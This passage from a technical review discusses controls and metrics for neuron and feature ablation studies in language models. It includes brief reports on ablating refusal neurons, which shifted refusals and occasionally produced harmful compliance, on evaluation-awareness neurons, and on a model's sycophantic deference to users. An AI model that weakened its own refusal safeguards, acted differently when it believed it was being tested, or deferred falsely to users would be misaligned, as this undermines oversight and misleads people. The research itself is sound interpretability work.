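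More random draws would lower the p-value but would not show whether the effect is concentrated in a few units. If the sets are large enough, a ranking only slightly better than chance will beat nearly every random set, even when thousands of units share the behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a proposed circuit with a distribution of random circuits, and the researcher can make the test harder by increasing the size of the random circuits or the fraction of them that the proposed one must beat. Beating random sets ten times as large is a much stronger result than beating sets of the same size.

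Pooling results across models and tasks can partly make up for having few random sets. If the top set beats all three random sets in each of five independent experiments, the probability of this by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) provides a larger example, using models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In 94 of 96 comparisons, task scores were lower after ablating the top 10% of neurons for a domain, such as mathematics, than after ablating a random 10%. Chance could not plausibly explain this result if the comparisons were independent, but many share a model or an ablated set, so they provide less evidence than 96 independent comparisons would. The pooled result supports the conclusion that the ranking method generally finds important neurons, but it can't establish that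 any particular set is exceptional.

### A 221-fold advantage over random neurons

A comparison with random units can look impressive, as in an online research forum post about Gemma 2 2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons. The author used two prompts that asked how to pick a lock. Given only the question, the model repeated it, starting with "How". When the question followed a conversation in which the model had agreed to help, the answer began with "Well". The author ranked the neurons by activation difference × gradient and copied the activations of the top 100 from the second prompt into the first. This raised the logit of "Well" relative to "How" by 11.06. Copying the activations of random neurons raised it by 0.05, so the author called the chosen set 221 times as effective.

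One commenter found this unsurprising, arguing that even if the neurons were random, some small set would have a large effect, and sorting by gradient would make that set especially easy to find.

A calculation supports this objection. Suppose the neurons' effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, so that no group of neurons stands apart. The 100 largest of 239,616 effects would average about 3.6σ and total about 360σ. The total for a random 100 would average zero, with a standard deviation of 10σ. The top 100 would therefore have 36 times the effect of a typical random set, while accounting for only 0.4% of the total positive effect. A ratio of 221 may point to a more uneven distribution than a bell curve, but when random effects average close to zero, a slightly different draw can change the ratio greatly. If the random result had been 0.20 instead of 0.05,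 the ratio would have been 55.

The author replied that the ranking multiplied each neuron's gradient by its change between the prompts, rather than using the gradient alone. This filtered out the many neurons that had a high gradient but barely changed, and the many that changed a lot but had almost no gradient. That explains why the ranking works, but it doesn't answer the objection. The product is itself an estimate of each neuron's effect, so sorting by it selects large effects even more directly than sorting by gradient does.

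The author was also surprised that the top-ranked neurons were easier to interpret. Their activations had sharper peaks, about twice as high as the average neuron's when measured in standard deviations. This is a separate claim from concentration, and the ranking may partly produce this result. The ranking favours neurons whose activations differ more between prompts, and the post reports that such neurons tended to have sharper peaks (a correlation of 0.39).

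Two other controls in the post are more informative than the random neurons. Most random neurons change little between the prompts, so copying their values barely disturbs the network. Reversing the change in each chosen neuron moved the logit difference by −23.13. The reversed change is as large as the original, so its opposite effect shows that not every disturbance of that size favours "Well". Making the original change at the wrong token moved the logit difference by only 0.75.

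### Controls that resemble the top set

A matched control removes one possible explanation for the top set's effect by giving the random units the same property. Matching by layer is the simplest case. Suppose all 50 strong units of the concentrated network are in one layer of 1,000 units. The top set might then do more damage only because that layer matters more than the others. If k(l) is the number of top-set units in layer l, N(l) the number of units in that layer and T(l) the sum of their effects, a control with the same number of units per layer has this average effect:

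sum over layers of k(l) × T(l)/N(l)

In the example, only one layer has any effect. Its units' effects add up to about 4.1, so random sets of 50 units from that layer have an average effect of 0.205, eight times that of random sets of 50 from the whole network.

| Comparison for the top 50 (effect 4.0) | Average effect | Top 50 ÷ comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any 50 units | 0.025 | 160 |
| Any 50 from the same layer | 0.205 | 20 |
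| Any 50 except the top 50 | 0.005 | 796 |
| The next-ranked 50 | 0.005 | 796 |

The same network and top set thus give ratios from 20 to about 800, depending on the control, so a paper that reports such a ratio has to state exactly how the control was drawn.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which studies neurons associated with a model remarking that it is being tested, combines two of these choices. Its random sets have as many neurons in each layer as the targeted set, which makes the comparison stricter, but they exclude the 50,000 highest-ranked neurons, which makes it more lenient. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing relevant neurons with irrelevant ones, but less suitable for measuring concentration, because it removes moderately important neurons that would narrow the gap between the effects of the targeted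 and random sets.

**Weight norm.** Ablating a unit with large outgoing weights can disturb the rest of the network more, whatever the unit's role. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating attention head 28 in layer 26 of Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with a similar activation norm, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with a similar output-weight norm. Large output weights may therefore account for most of the head's apparent importance.

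The head may still be important. Training may have given it large weights because the model depends on its output, and matching by weight norm would then hide part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The matched result supports only the narrower conclusion that heads with equally large output weights matter almost as much.

Researchers can match random sets on several properties at once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of models that defer to their users, zeroed 1,000 individual weights. It sorted the weights of each matrix into ten bins by size, then drew a random set with the same number of weights as the original set in each matrix and bin. The random set therefore could not do less damage merely because its weights were smaller or came from less sensitive matrices.

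Zeroing a unit whose activation is already near zero changes almost nothing. This matters particularly for learned features, because most of them are inactive on any one token. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* therefore used random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the 26 targeted features.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word. They compared each with a random feature from the same dictionary whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and dictionary, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than ablating the random features did. The difference persisted among the quarter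 of features with the weakest activations, so activation size alone does not explain it.

A control can also match the amount removed instead of the number of units. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added random features one at a time until the vector removed from the residual stream was about as long as the one for the target features. This helps test whether the target features matter because of what they carry, but the random set may contain more units than the target set.

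A researcher can test whether the top k units have a larger effect than those ranked just below them by ablating the next block, ranked k + 1 to 2k, on its own. This takes one extra run and no random draws. Suppose that 100 units contribute 0.04 each and the other 9,900 contribute 1.0 in total. Ablating the top 50 has an effect of 2.0, which is 80 times the average for 50 random units, but ablating the next 50 has the same effect. The number 50 then reflects the researcher's choice of k, not a boundary in the network. If the second block contains backups for the first, ablating it alone may have little effect, so it helps to ablate all 2k units together as well.

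All these comparisons measure damage to one behaviour. None of them removes selection bias, because the top set is the only one the researcher picks for its high scores. Ablating units ranked for another task tests specificity, which the next section covers.

### How many random units equal the top k?

A researcher can also fix the amount of damage and count the random units needed to cause it. This count is the *random-equivalent budget*. In the concentrated network, it takes 8,000 random units on average to match the damage from the top 50, which is 160 times as many. Comparing the damage from equal numbers of units gives the same ratio because the units' effects add. When effects don't add, the two ratios can differ greatly.

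Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used this kind of comparison on a network that learned to stop at a reward on a simulated track. They ranked neurons by how far inactivating each one shifted the stopping place. They then inactivated neurons in ranked order, in random order and in orders based on other measures, and counted how many it took to halve the reward in each case. Halving is a convenient target because the change is large enough to distinguish from noise, but performance can still fall further.

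The smallest ablation budget comes from Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe "keystone neurons" in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They count any row or column of a weight matrix in the attention step or the MLP as a neuron, so the term covers more than MLP neurons. They recorded activations on four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a problem in Chinese. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their layer and module on all four prompts, then zeroed a growing share of this list until the model failed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed when they had zeroed 90 of its 1,245,184 neurons, or 0.0072%.

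The table gives the results for that model. The benchmarks test general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH500), arithmetic in several languages (MGSM) and coding (EvalPlus). Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so higher is worse.

| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 | 11.8 |
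| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.770 | 0.545 | 11.8 |
| 90 high-norm | 0.676 | 0.295 | 0.645 | 0.443 | 13.6 |
| 1,408 random | 0.705 | 0.478 | 0.802 | 0.537 | 12.0 |
| 14,272 random | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.398 | 0.299 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 random | 0.214 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 random | 0.186 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 447 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

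Ji and colleagues also drew 90 random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time, such as the attention queries or the MLP's up-projection. No benchmark score fell by more than 0.046, so the collapse does not come from one fragile type of matrix. They don't state how many draws the 90-neuron random control used, and this matters for some of their other models. In Qwen3 8B, zeroing 126 random neurons lowered the MATH500 score from 0.942 to 0.638 but left MMLU unchanged. A single unlucky draw could explain this drop, but it could also happen because long calculations are generally sensitive to small disturbances.

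Ablating the high-norm neurons did partial damage, and did more in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where it removed 40% of the MMLU score and 86% of the MATH500 score. The keystone neurons look less exceptional next to high-norm neurons than next to random ones. However, this test compares two rankings, whereas a matched control would use random neurons with the same norms as the keystone set.

Zero ablation does not explain the collapse either. All four scores stayed at 0 when Ji and colleagues replaced the 90 activations with their averages over a response, or replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and module.

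The number of random neurons that matches the keystone set depends on how damage is measured. All four benchmark scores reach 0 only when 144,064 random neurons are ablated, about 1,600 times the size of the keystone set. But at 43,136, the model has already lost its mathematics and coding ability, and its MMLU score is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. By that standard, the factor is about 480. Raising perplexity to 522, as ablating the keystone set does, takes somewhat more than 72,000 random neurons, a factor of about 800.

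These counts also show that kT/N can badly underestimate the damage from removing large sets. The 14,272 random neurons are about 1.1% of the total, yet removing them lowers the MMLU score by 30% and the MATH500 score by 74%. Because the damage grows much faster than the number of neurons, the budget reflects both how much depends on the 90 neurons and how well the model tolerates widespread damage.

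The paper's percentages and neuron counts do not quite agree. Ji and colleagues label the last step of the sweep 10%, but 144,064 is 11.6% of 1,245,184. All the counts in the sweep match the labeled percentages of a larger total, 1,441,792, when rounded down within each layer and matrix. That total would result from counting 4,096 neurons per layer for the attention keys and another 4,096 for the values, when this model has 1,024 of each. If the labels are right and the counts wrong, the last step removed about 124,000 neurons, still nearly 1,400 times as many as the keystone set.

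The controls do not include the next 90 neurons in the ranking. These would be the closest available comparison, because the top 90 are the most active neurons and random sets can't match their activation size. If removing only the next 90 also brought the scores to 0, the model would depend on highly active neurons more generally, and 90 would only be the number at which the search stopped.

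## How much of a behaviour do small ranked sets carry in experiments?

Ablating a small ranked set sometimes removes most of a behaviour, sometimes a little of it and sometimes none. Even a large effect is ambiguous, because ablating units that the whole network depends on will damage every behaviour. Researchers therefore need to check whether the ablation damages other behaviours too.

### Language, reasoning and social inference

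Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by finding where activity is higher when the person reads sentences than when they read strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each unit was one dimension of the residual stream at the output of one layer. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all twelve words long, and ranked the units by Welch's t-value, with those that responded more strongly to sentences at the top.

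They ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the units. For comparison, they also ablated three random sets of the same size in each model, drawn from the remaining units. One of their three benchmarks, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar or meaning. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

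The table averages the BLiMP results over the ten models. The intact models score 82.7%, 32.7 points above guessing. The last two columns show how much of that margin each ablation removed.

| Units ablated | Accuracy, top-ranked | Accuracy, random | Margin lost, top-ranked | Margin lost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 0.25% | 67.7% | 82.5% | 46% | 0.4% |
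| 0.5% | 62.9% | 82.0% | 61% | 2% |
| 1% | 58.7% | 80.8% | 73% | 6% |

The top 0.125% of units account for a third of the margin, and the top 1% account for about three quarters. Ablating the highest-ranked units therefore does the most damage per unit, but ablating more units keeps increasing the damage throughout this range.

AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise the results on all three benchmarks with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With 0.125% of units ablated, d was 0.8 for the top-ranked units, which by convention is a large effect, and 0.1 for the random ones. But d compares the fall in scores with their spread, so it doesn't measure the share of the ability that the units carry.

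The averages also hide large differences between models. In Gemma 2B, the top 0.125% is only 46 units, and ablating them lowered BLiMP accuracy from 81.1% to 56.3%, which removed 80% of the margin above chance. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top 0.125% is 163 units, and ablating them lowered accuracy only from 81.9% to 79.6%. Ablating a random 1% of Gemma 2B's units also lowered its accuracy, to 72.2% on average, but with only three draws, one unusually damaging set could account for much of the drop.

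The same procedure worked much less well for reasoning and social inference. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activations on 100 hard and 100 easy arithmetic problems. To find social units, they compared activations on ten stories about a person's false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or map. They then tested ten instruction-tuned models on the questions that should depend most on those units. Ablating the top 1% of units did more damage than ablating random units in only three models for reasoning and four for social inference.

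Without a control, the social results for Phi-3.5 Mini would have been misleading. Each test story describes someone moving an object, and the model has to choose between two locations. On stories where a character missed the move and so has a false belief, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 17.8% when the model's top-ranked social units were ablated, and to the same 17.8% on average when random units were ablated. On stories where the character saw the move, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 98.5% with the social units ablated and to 96.9% with random ones. Both ablations seem to have pushed the model towards naming the object's real location, whatever the character believed.

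In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating the selected social units lowered average accuracy on the same test from 70.6% to 66.8%, while ablating random units lowered it further, to 53.5%. The t-values are noisy because each condition had only ten stories, so the ranking may have missed the units that matter.

### Refusal and sycophancy

Liu and colleagues studied refusals in Qwen3 4B, which has 350,208 MLP neurons. They ranked the neurons on 16 harmful prompts by multiplying each neuron's coupling by its activation change. Their score was the gap between the logits of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and those of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They tested the ablations on 200 other harmful prompts.

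| Neurons ablated | Change in the refusal gap |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | −1.8% |
| Top 20 | −39.7% |
| Top 50 | −56.6% |
| Top 100 | −64.3% |
| Top 200 | −71.3% |
| 50 control neurons | +0.2% |

By this score, 0.014% of the neurons account for more than half of the behaviour. However, the score covers only the first word of the response, and the neurons affect how the model words a refusal much more than whether it helps. Liu and colleagues classified full responses to 520 harmful requests and found that ablating the 50 neurons changed the type of response in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or dangerous. The ablation produced harmful compliance in only three cases, all with disclaimers.

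Their most striking result was in Qwen3.5 2B, where ablating 20 neurons reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Over multi-turn conversations, the model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%) before the ablation and on none after it. If the ablation had no effect, a difference this large in this direction would arise by chance about once in 6,000 tries.

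Liu and colleagues report this result in their summary without a random control. The control above, from a different behaviour in a larger model, makes it unlikely that 20 random neurons would have had the same effect. But a 2-billion-parameter model may be easier to disturb, so the sycophancy result needs its own control.

The ablation also suppressed the model's corrections of false claims in single-turn questions. Doubling the activations of ten of the neurons raised the rate of factual correction from 52% to 88% on 200 questions. Liu and colleagues therefore describe a "second-guessing" circuit. A model that never reconsiders will leave false premises unchallenged as well as resist persistent users, so the fall to 0% overstates how specific the 20 neurons are to sycophancy.

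### When the top-ranked units do little

The same ranking failed for most of the behaviours that Liu and colleagues tried. They applied it to eight behaviours in Qwen3 4B and found effective neurons for only refusal and sycophancy. For the other six, ablating the top 50 neurons had no effect:

- choosing between English and Chinese
- recalling facts
- reasoning step by step
- recognising mathematics problems
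- calling tools
- writing code

Ablating 200 of the language-choice neurons also produced no Chinese output. Even the top 50 neurons in a ranking may all matter little. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons' activations changed strongly between the two versions of the input but were only weakly coupled to the answer. They conclude that attention carries these behaviours. Their ranking covers only MLP neurons, so a few attention heads could still account for much of the effect.

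In a model of gene activity, ablating top-ranked attention heads did less damage than ablating random ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that has 324 attention heads and takes the genes active in a cell as input instead of words. Biologists hope that strong attention between two genes means that one regulates the other, so Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs.

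The test was to predict which genes change activity when an experimenter suppresses a particular gene. The score was AUROC, the probability that a gene whose activity changed is ranked above one whose activity did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Heads ablated | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| Random 20 | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

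Ablating the top 50 heads and ablating 20 random heads both caused small falls, but only the fall for the random heads was statistically significant. Those 20 heads were 6% of the total, and ablating them removed about 3% of the margin above guessing. Kendiukhov measured this fall across 280 suppressed genes, so even a small average difference was detectable.

One explanation is that matching a database, like selectivity, is only an observational criterion. Another is that the score in the ablation tests came from attention in layer 13, since the intact score equals the one Kendiukhov reports for that layer. Ablating anything after that layer's attention step could not then change the score, which would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 when all 18 heads in layer 14, or the MLPs of layers 13 to 15, were removed. The match to known regulation was strongest in late layers, so a random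 set would contain more early heads than the ranked set, and the output of early heads does reach layer 13. A control with the same number of heads in each layer as the ranked set would distinguish the two explanations.

Highly selective features can also carry only part of a behaviour. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model chooses the right one of two names. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one feature that responded strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. Ablating the 15 most selective features lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety compared these scores only with the intact model's, but a random control would not change the conclusion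 that a 10% fall is small.

Each of the fifteen features concerns a single name, so ablating them together is a smaller intervention than it sounds. Munigety ablated ten of them one at a time. Each ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.65 on average on prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. If the 16 names are equally common, ablating all ten should lower the overall average by 10/16 × 0.65, or 0.41. The measured fall was 0.39. The joint ablation therefore removes at most about one relevant feature from each prompt. That feature carries roughly a sixth of the logit difference, and the rest comes from elsewhere in the network.

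Within this group, the more selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but ablating it lowered the difference by 1.16. The correlation between this activity ratio and the effect was −0.56, but with ten features, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The result is weak evidence that ranking features by selectivity is harmful, but it doesn't support ranking them that way. Morcos and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers.

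The effect of these features also depended on the wording of the prompts. When Munigety rephrased them, the features remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A set of features may therefore account for much less of a behaviour on one kind of prompt than on another.

### Does the set serve this behaviour or all of them?

*Specificity* is how much more ablating a set of units harms the target behaviour than other behaviours. A random control can't measure it, because ablating units that every behaviour depends on will also do far more damage than ablating random ones.

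In the extreme case, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that zeroing three neurons wrecked a model with 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed neurons in ranked order until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took very few neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹.

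Lost information alone can't explain a perplexity that high. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand in models like these. The damaged model must be giving the correct tokens almost no probability. Zeroing the three neurons probably gave the later layers inputs unlike anything in training, which is the second kind of spoofing described earlier.

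Qin and colleagues also found the same three neurons in every text they used that was longer than ten tokens, and ablating them ruined performance on every benchmark they tried. If a researcher studying only subject-verb agreement had ranked these neurons at the top, ablating them would destroy agreement, while ablating three random neurons would almost certainly do nothing. The behaviour would look highly concentrated, although the neurons have no particular connection to agreement. The same caution applies to the keystone neurons, since ablating them took all four benchmark scores to zero.

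The language-selective units raise a milder form of this problem. With the top 1% of these units ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool" and repetitions of "fool", whereas with random units ablated it finished the sentence correctly. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't perform any task given to it in words. They found that the units respond more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, but that measures the units' activity rather than their effect. Damaged grammar alone can't show whether the units are specific to language or needed for any sensible output.

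### Comparing the circuits of six tasks

Li and Subramani tested specificity systematically by ablating the units for one task and measuring the damage to others. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions
- choosing the right one of two names
- answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, which the prompt states
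- answering easy science exam questions
- answering hard science exam questions

They repeated the experiment with coarse and fine units. The coarse units, which they call *components*, were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine units were individual MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of those. They ranked both kinds with integrated gradients and with RelP, and built a circuit for each task.

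1. Rank the units separately on each of 1,000 examples and keep the top 10% for each example.
2. Put a unit in the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of these lists.
3. Zero the whole circuit and measure accuracy on 200 other examples.

To measure *necessity*, they compared this accuracy with that under a "capacity-conserved" control, a random set of as many units of the same types from outside the circuit:

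necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

The *specificity gap* for a task is how much ablating its own circuit lowers its accuracy, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five circuits. If a task loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 30 without another task's, the gap is 30 points. A gap of 0 means that ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy just as much on average.

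They also measured *reuse*, the average share of each example's own list that belongs to the task's circuit. When reuse is high, mostly the same units matter on every example, which Li and Subramani call consistency.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
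| Specificity gap with mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The component circuits are consistent but not specific to their tasks. Under integrated gradients, ablating a task's circuit lowers accuracy on that task far more than ablating the control, but ablating an unrelated task's circuit lowers it almost exactly as much. A researcher who looked at only one task would miss this and conclude that its circuit had been found.

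The contents of these circuits largely explain this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. For addition, an average of 23.7 of the top 24 components (10%) are MLP blocks. Ablating the circuit therefore removes almost every MLP block in the model, and the model could perform few tasks without them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuits contain an average of 28 MLP blocks, which is all the model has.

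This also weakens the necessity result for components. Once a circuit contains more than half of a model's MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to build a control with the same mix of component types. The control therefore contains fewer MLP blocks than the circuit, and part of the 0.56 may reflect that difference. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in most cases, and its component circuits have a necessity of only 0.11. The average specificity gap of these circuits is 5.4 points, but it comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

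A task's circuit might still contain a task-specific part that the shared components obscure. To check, Li and Subramani took only the components that appeared in every example's list, compared the circuits of two tasks at a time, and ablated the shared and unshared parts separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the part unique to a task generally harmed other tasks about as much as its own, or more. The exception was again addition, whose unique components accounted for 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

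The shared components can still matter despite their low specificity. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn general operations and use them for many tasks, which could help them generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Two of the heads attend to the relevant words whatever the task, and the third attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These components may well be part of how the model adds numbers, but finding them does little to explain how that differs from the way it answers science questions.

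The neuron circuits are far more specific, but ablating them still reduces accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit found with integrated gradients contains 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26% to 31%. With only a random control, the whole fall would seem to come from ablating the task's own neurons in particular, although ablating other tasks' neurons can cause a substantial part of it.

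Neuron circuits are also much less consistent. In the typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's list belong to the task's circuit. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 75% of the lists instead of half, reuse fell below 2%, and at 85% it was practically zero.

Reuse may be low partly because the lists are long. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of those near the bottom may matter so little that chance decides which ones make the list. The small part that recurs across examples still accounts for about half of the accuracy on average across the five models. So the model uses some of the same neurons each time, but the task's circuit omits most of the neurons that the ranking selects for any one example.

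Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B and found nearly the same average specificity gap as with neurons (28.3% of intact accuracy, compared with 29.7%). Average reuse was higher, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%. The feature circuits had 226 features on average, about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits.

On the name task, ablating such a circuit, made up of the 256 features that recurred across examples, left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template shared by all the examples, and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Ablating a ranked set can therefore have no effect on a task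 even when a small share of the features carries most of the effect on each example.

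## How is concentration put into a number, and when is the number misleading?

A measure of concentration reduces the effects of many units to one number, so researchers can compare behaviours, models or kinds of unit. The common measures can give conflicting results for the same network. A larger problem is that researchers often calculate them from the effects of ablating units one at a time, and those effects may not add up to the effect of ablating the units together.

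### Six measures on the six-unit network

A unit's share, p, is its effect divided by the total. In the six-unit network from earlier, the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The table compares this network with the two extremes.

| Measure | Six-unit network | Six equal units | One unit carries everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 2 units | 80% | 33% | 100% |
| Smallest k that reaches 80% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
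| Area between the ranked and random curves | 0.27 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.54 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Share of the first unit | 50% | 17% | 100% |
| Effective number of units, 1/Σp² | 2.83 | 6 | 1 |

The area is the region between the ranked and random curves when the share of the effect is plotted against the fraction of units ablated. The ranked curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the random curve is on average a straight diagonal. The gaps between the two curves, listed earlier for k = 1 to 5, add up to 1.63 times the total effect. Each step covers a sixth of the units, so the area is 1.63/6, or 0.27. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, is twice this area.

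The *effective number of units* is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares. Here the squares add up to 0.3538, which gives 2.83. By this measure, the effect is as concentrated as it would be if 2.83 units shared it equally.

The Gini coefficient depends heavily on how many inactive units a researcher includes. Adding 94 inactive units to the six-unit network raises it from 0.54 to 0.97, but the effective number stays at 2.83 and two units still account for 80% of the total effect. A Gini coefficient near 1 is therefore unremarkable for learned features, most of which are inactive on any one input.

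The first unit's share has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every other unit. In the concentrated network of 10,000 units described earlier, 50 units carry 80% of the effect, the Gini coefficient is 0.80, and the effective number is 78, but the first unit's share is only 1.6%.

### Ratios and negative effects

Some papers divide the top-k effect by the random effect instead. This ratio is unstable when the random effect is close to zero, as with the 221-fold result for Gemma 2 2B. On the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues used for ranking, ablating the top 50 refusal neurons lowered the refusal gap by 64%. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers raised it by 0.2%, and ablating 50 from early layers lowered it by 0.7%. The ratio is −320 with the same-layer control and 91 with the early-layer control. The differences, 64.2 and 63.3 percentage points, are almost the same, so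 a difference is the better summary.

Negative effects make shares hard to interpret. The four units from earlier contribute 5, −4, 3 and −1, for a total of 3. The unit at 5 accounts for 167% of the total, 62.5% of the positive effects, or 38% of the effects counted without their signs. The effective number calculated from the signed shares is 0.18, which is meaningless. Even "the smallest k that reaches 80%" becomes ambiguous, because ablating the units from most positive to most negative lowers the score by a cumulative 5, 8, 7 and then 3. The first unit alone exceeds 80% of the final effect, but reaching 80% of the peak takes two units.

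Real networks also have units with negative effects. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), ablating a few attention heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a small language model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on held-out problems. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, studied a network that reconstructs speech from brain recordings. When they copied the top k neurons' activations from spoken into imagined speech, the reconstruction improved at first, then got worse as k grew.

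One solution is to add up only the positive effects and report the negative ones separately, as *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does. The experiment measured how strongly a model preferred an option with the right name over one with the right description, a gap of 7.5 logits on average. Of the 448 heads, the top ten accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty for 44%. But 21 heads each changed the gap by more than one logit when ablated alone. These effects can't all be separate parts of a 7.5-logit gap, so some must oppose or overlap with others. The 29% figure therefore can't be read as the top ten heads' share of the behaviour.

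### Adding single effects or ablating the units together

The *summed effect* of a set is the total of its members' effects when a researcher ablates each one alone, ΣE({u}). The *joint effect*, E(S), is the result of ablating them all at once. For two units, the difference between them is the *interaction*:

I(i, j) = E({i, j}) − E({i}) − E({j})

Four small networks show how the two quantities can differ.

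| Units | Summed effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two backups, either of which supplies the same 6 points | 0 | 6 |
| Two units that supply 6 points only in combination | 12 | 6 |
| Two opposed units, contributing 4 and −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three units in a network that overshoots its target | −3 | 3 |

Ablating either of the two backups alone shows no effect, as with P and Q earlier. If a third unit like R independently adds 2 points, it accounts for 100% of the summed effect, and the effective number of units is 1. That is the highest concentration the calculation can give, even though the unit supplies only a quarter of the 8 points.

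For a pair of opposed units, the summed and joint effects are both zero, even though ablating either unit alone changes the score by 4. A researcher who scores units in groups would overlook both units.

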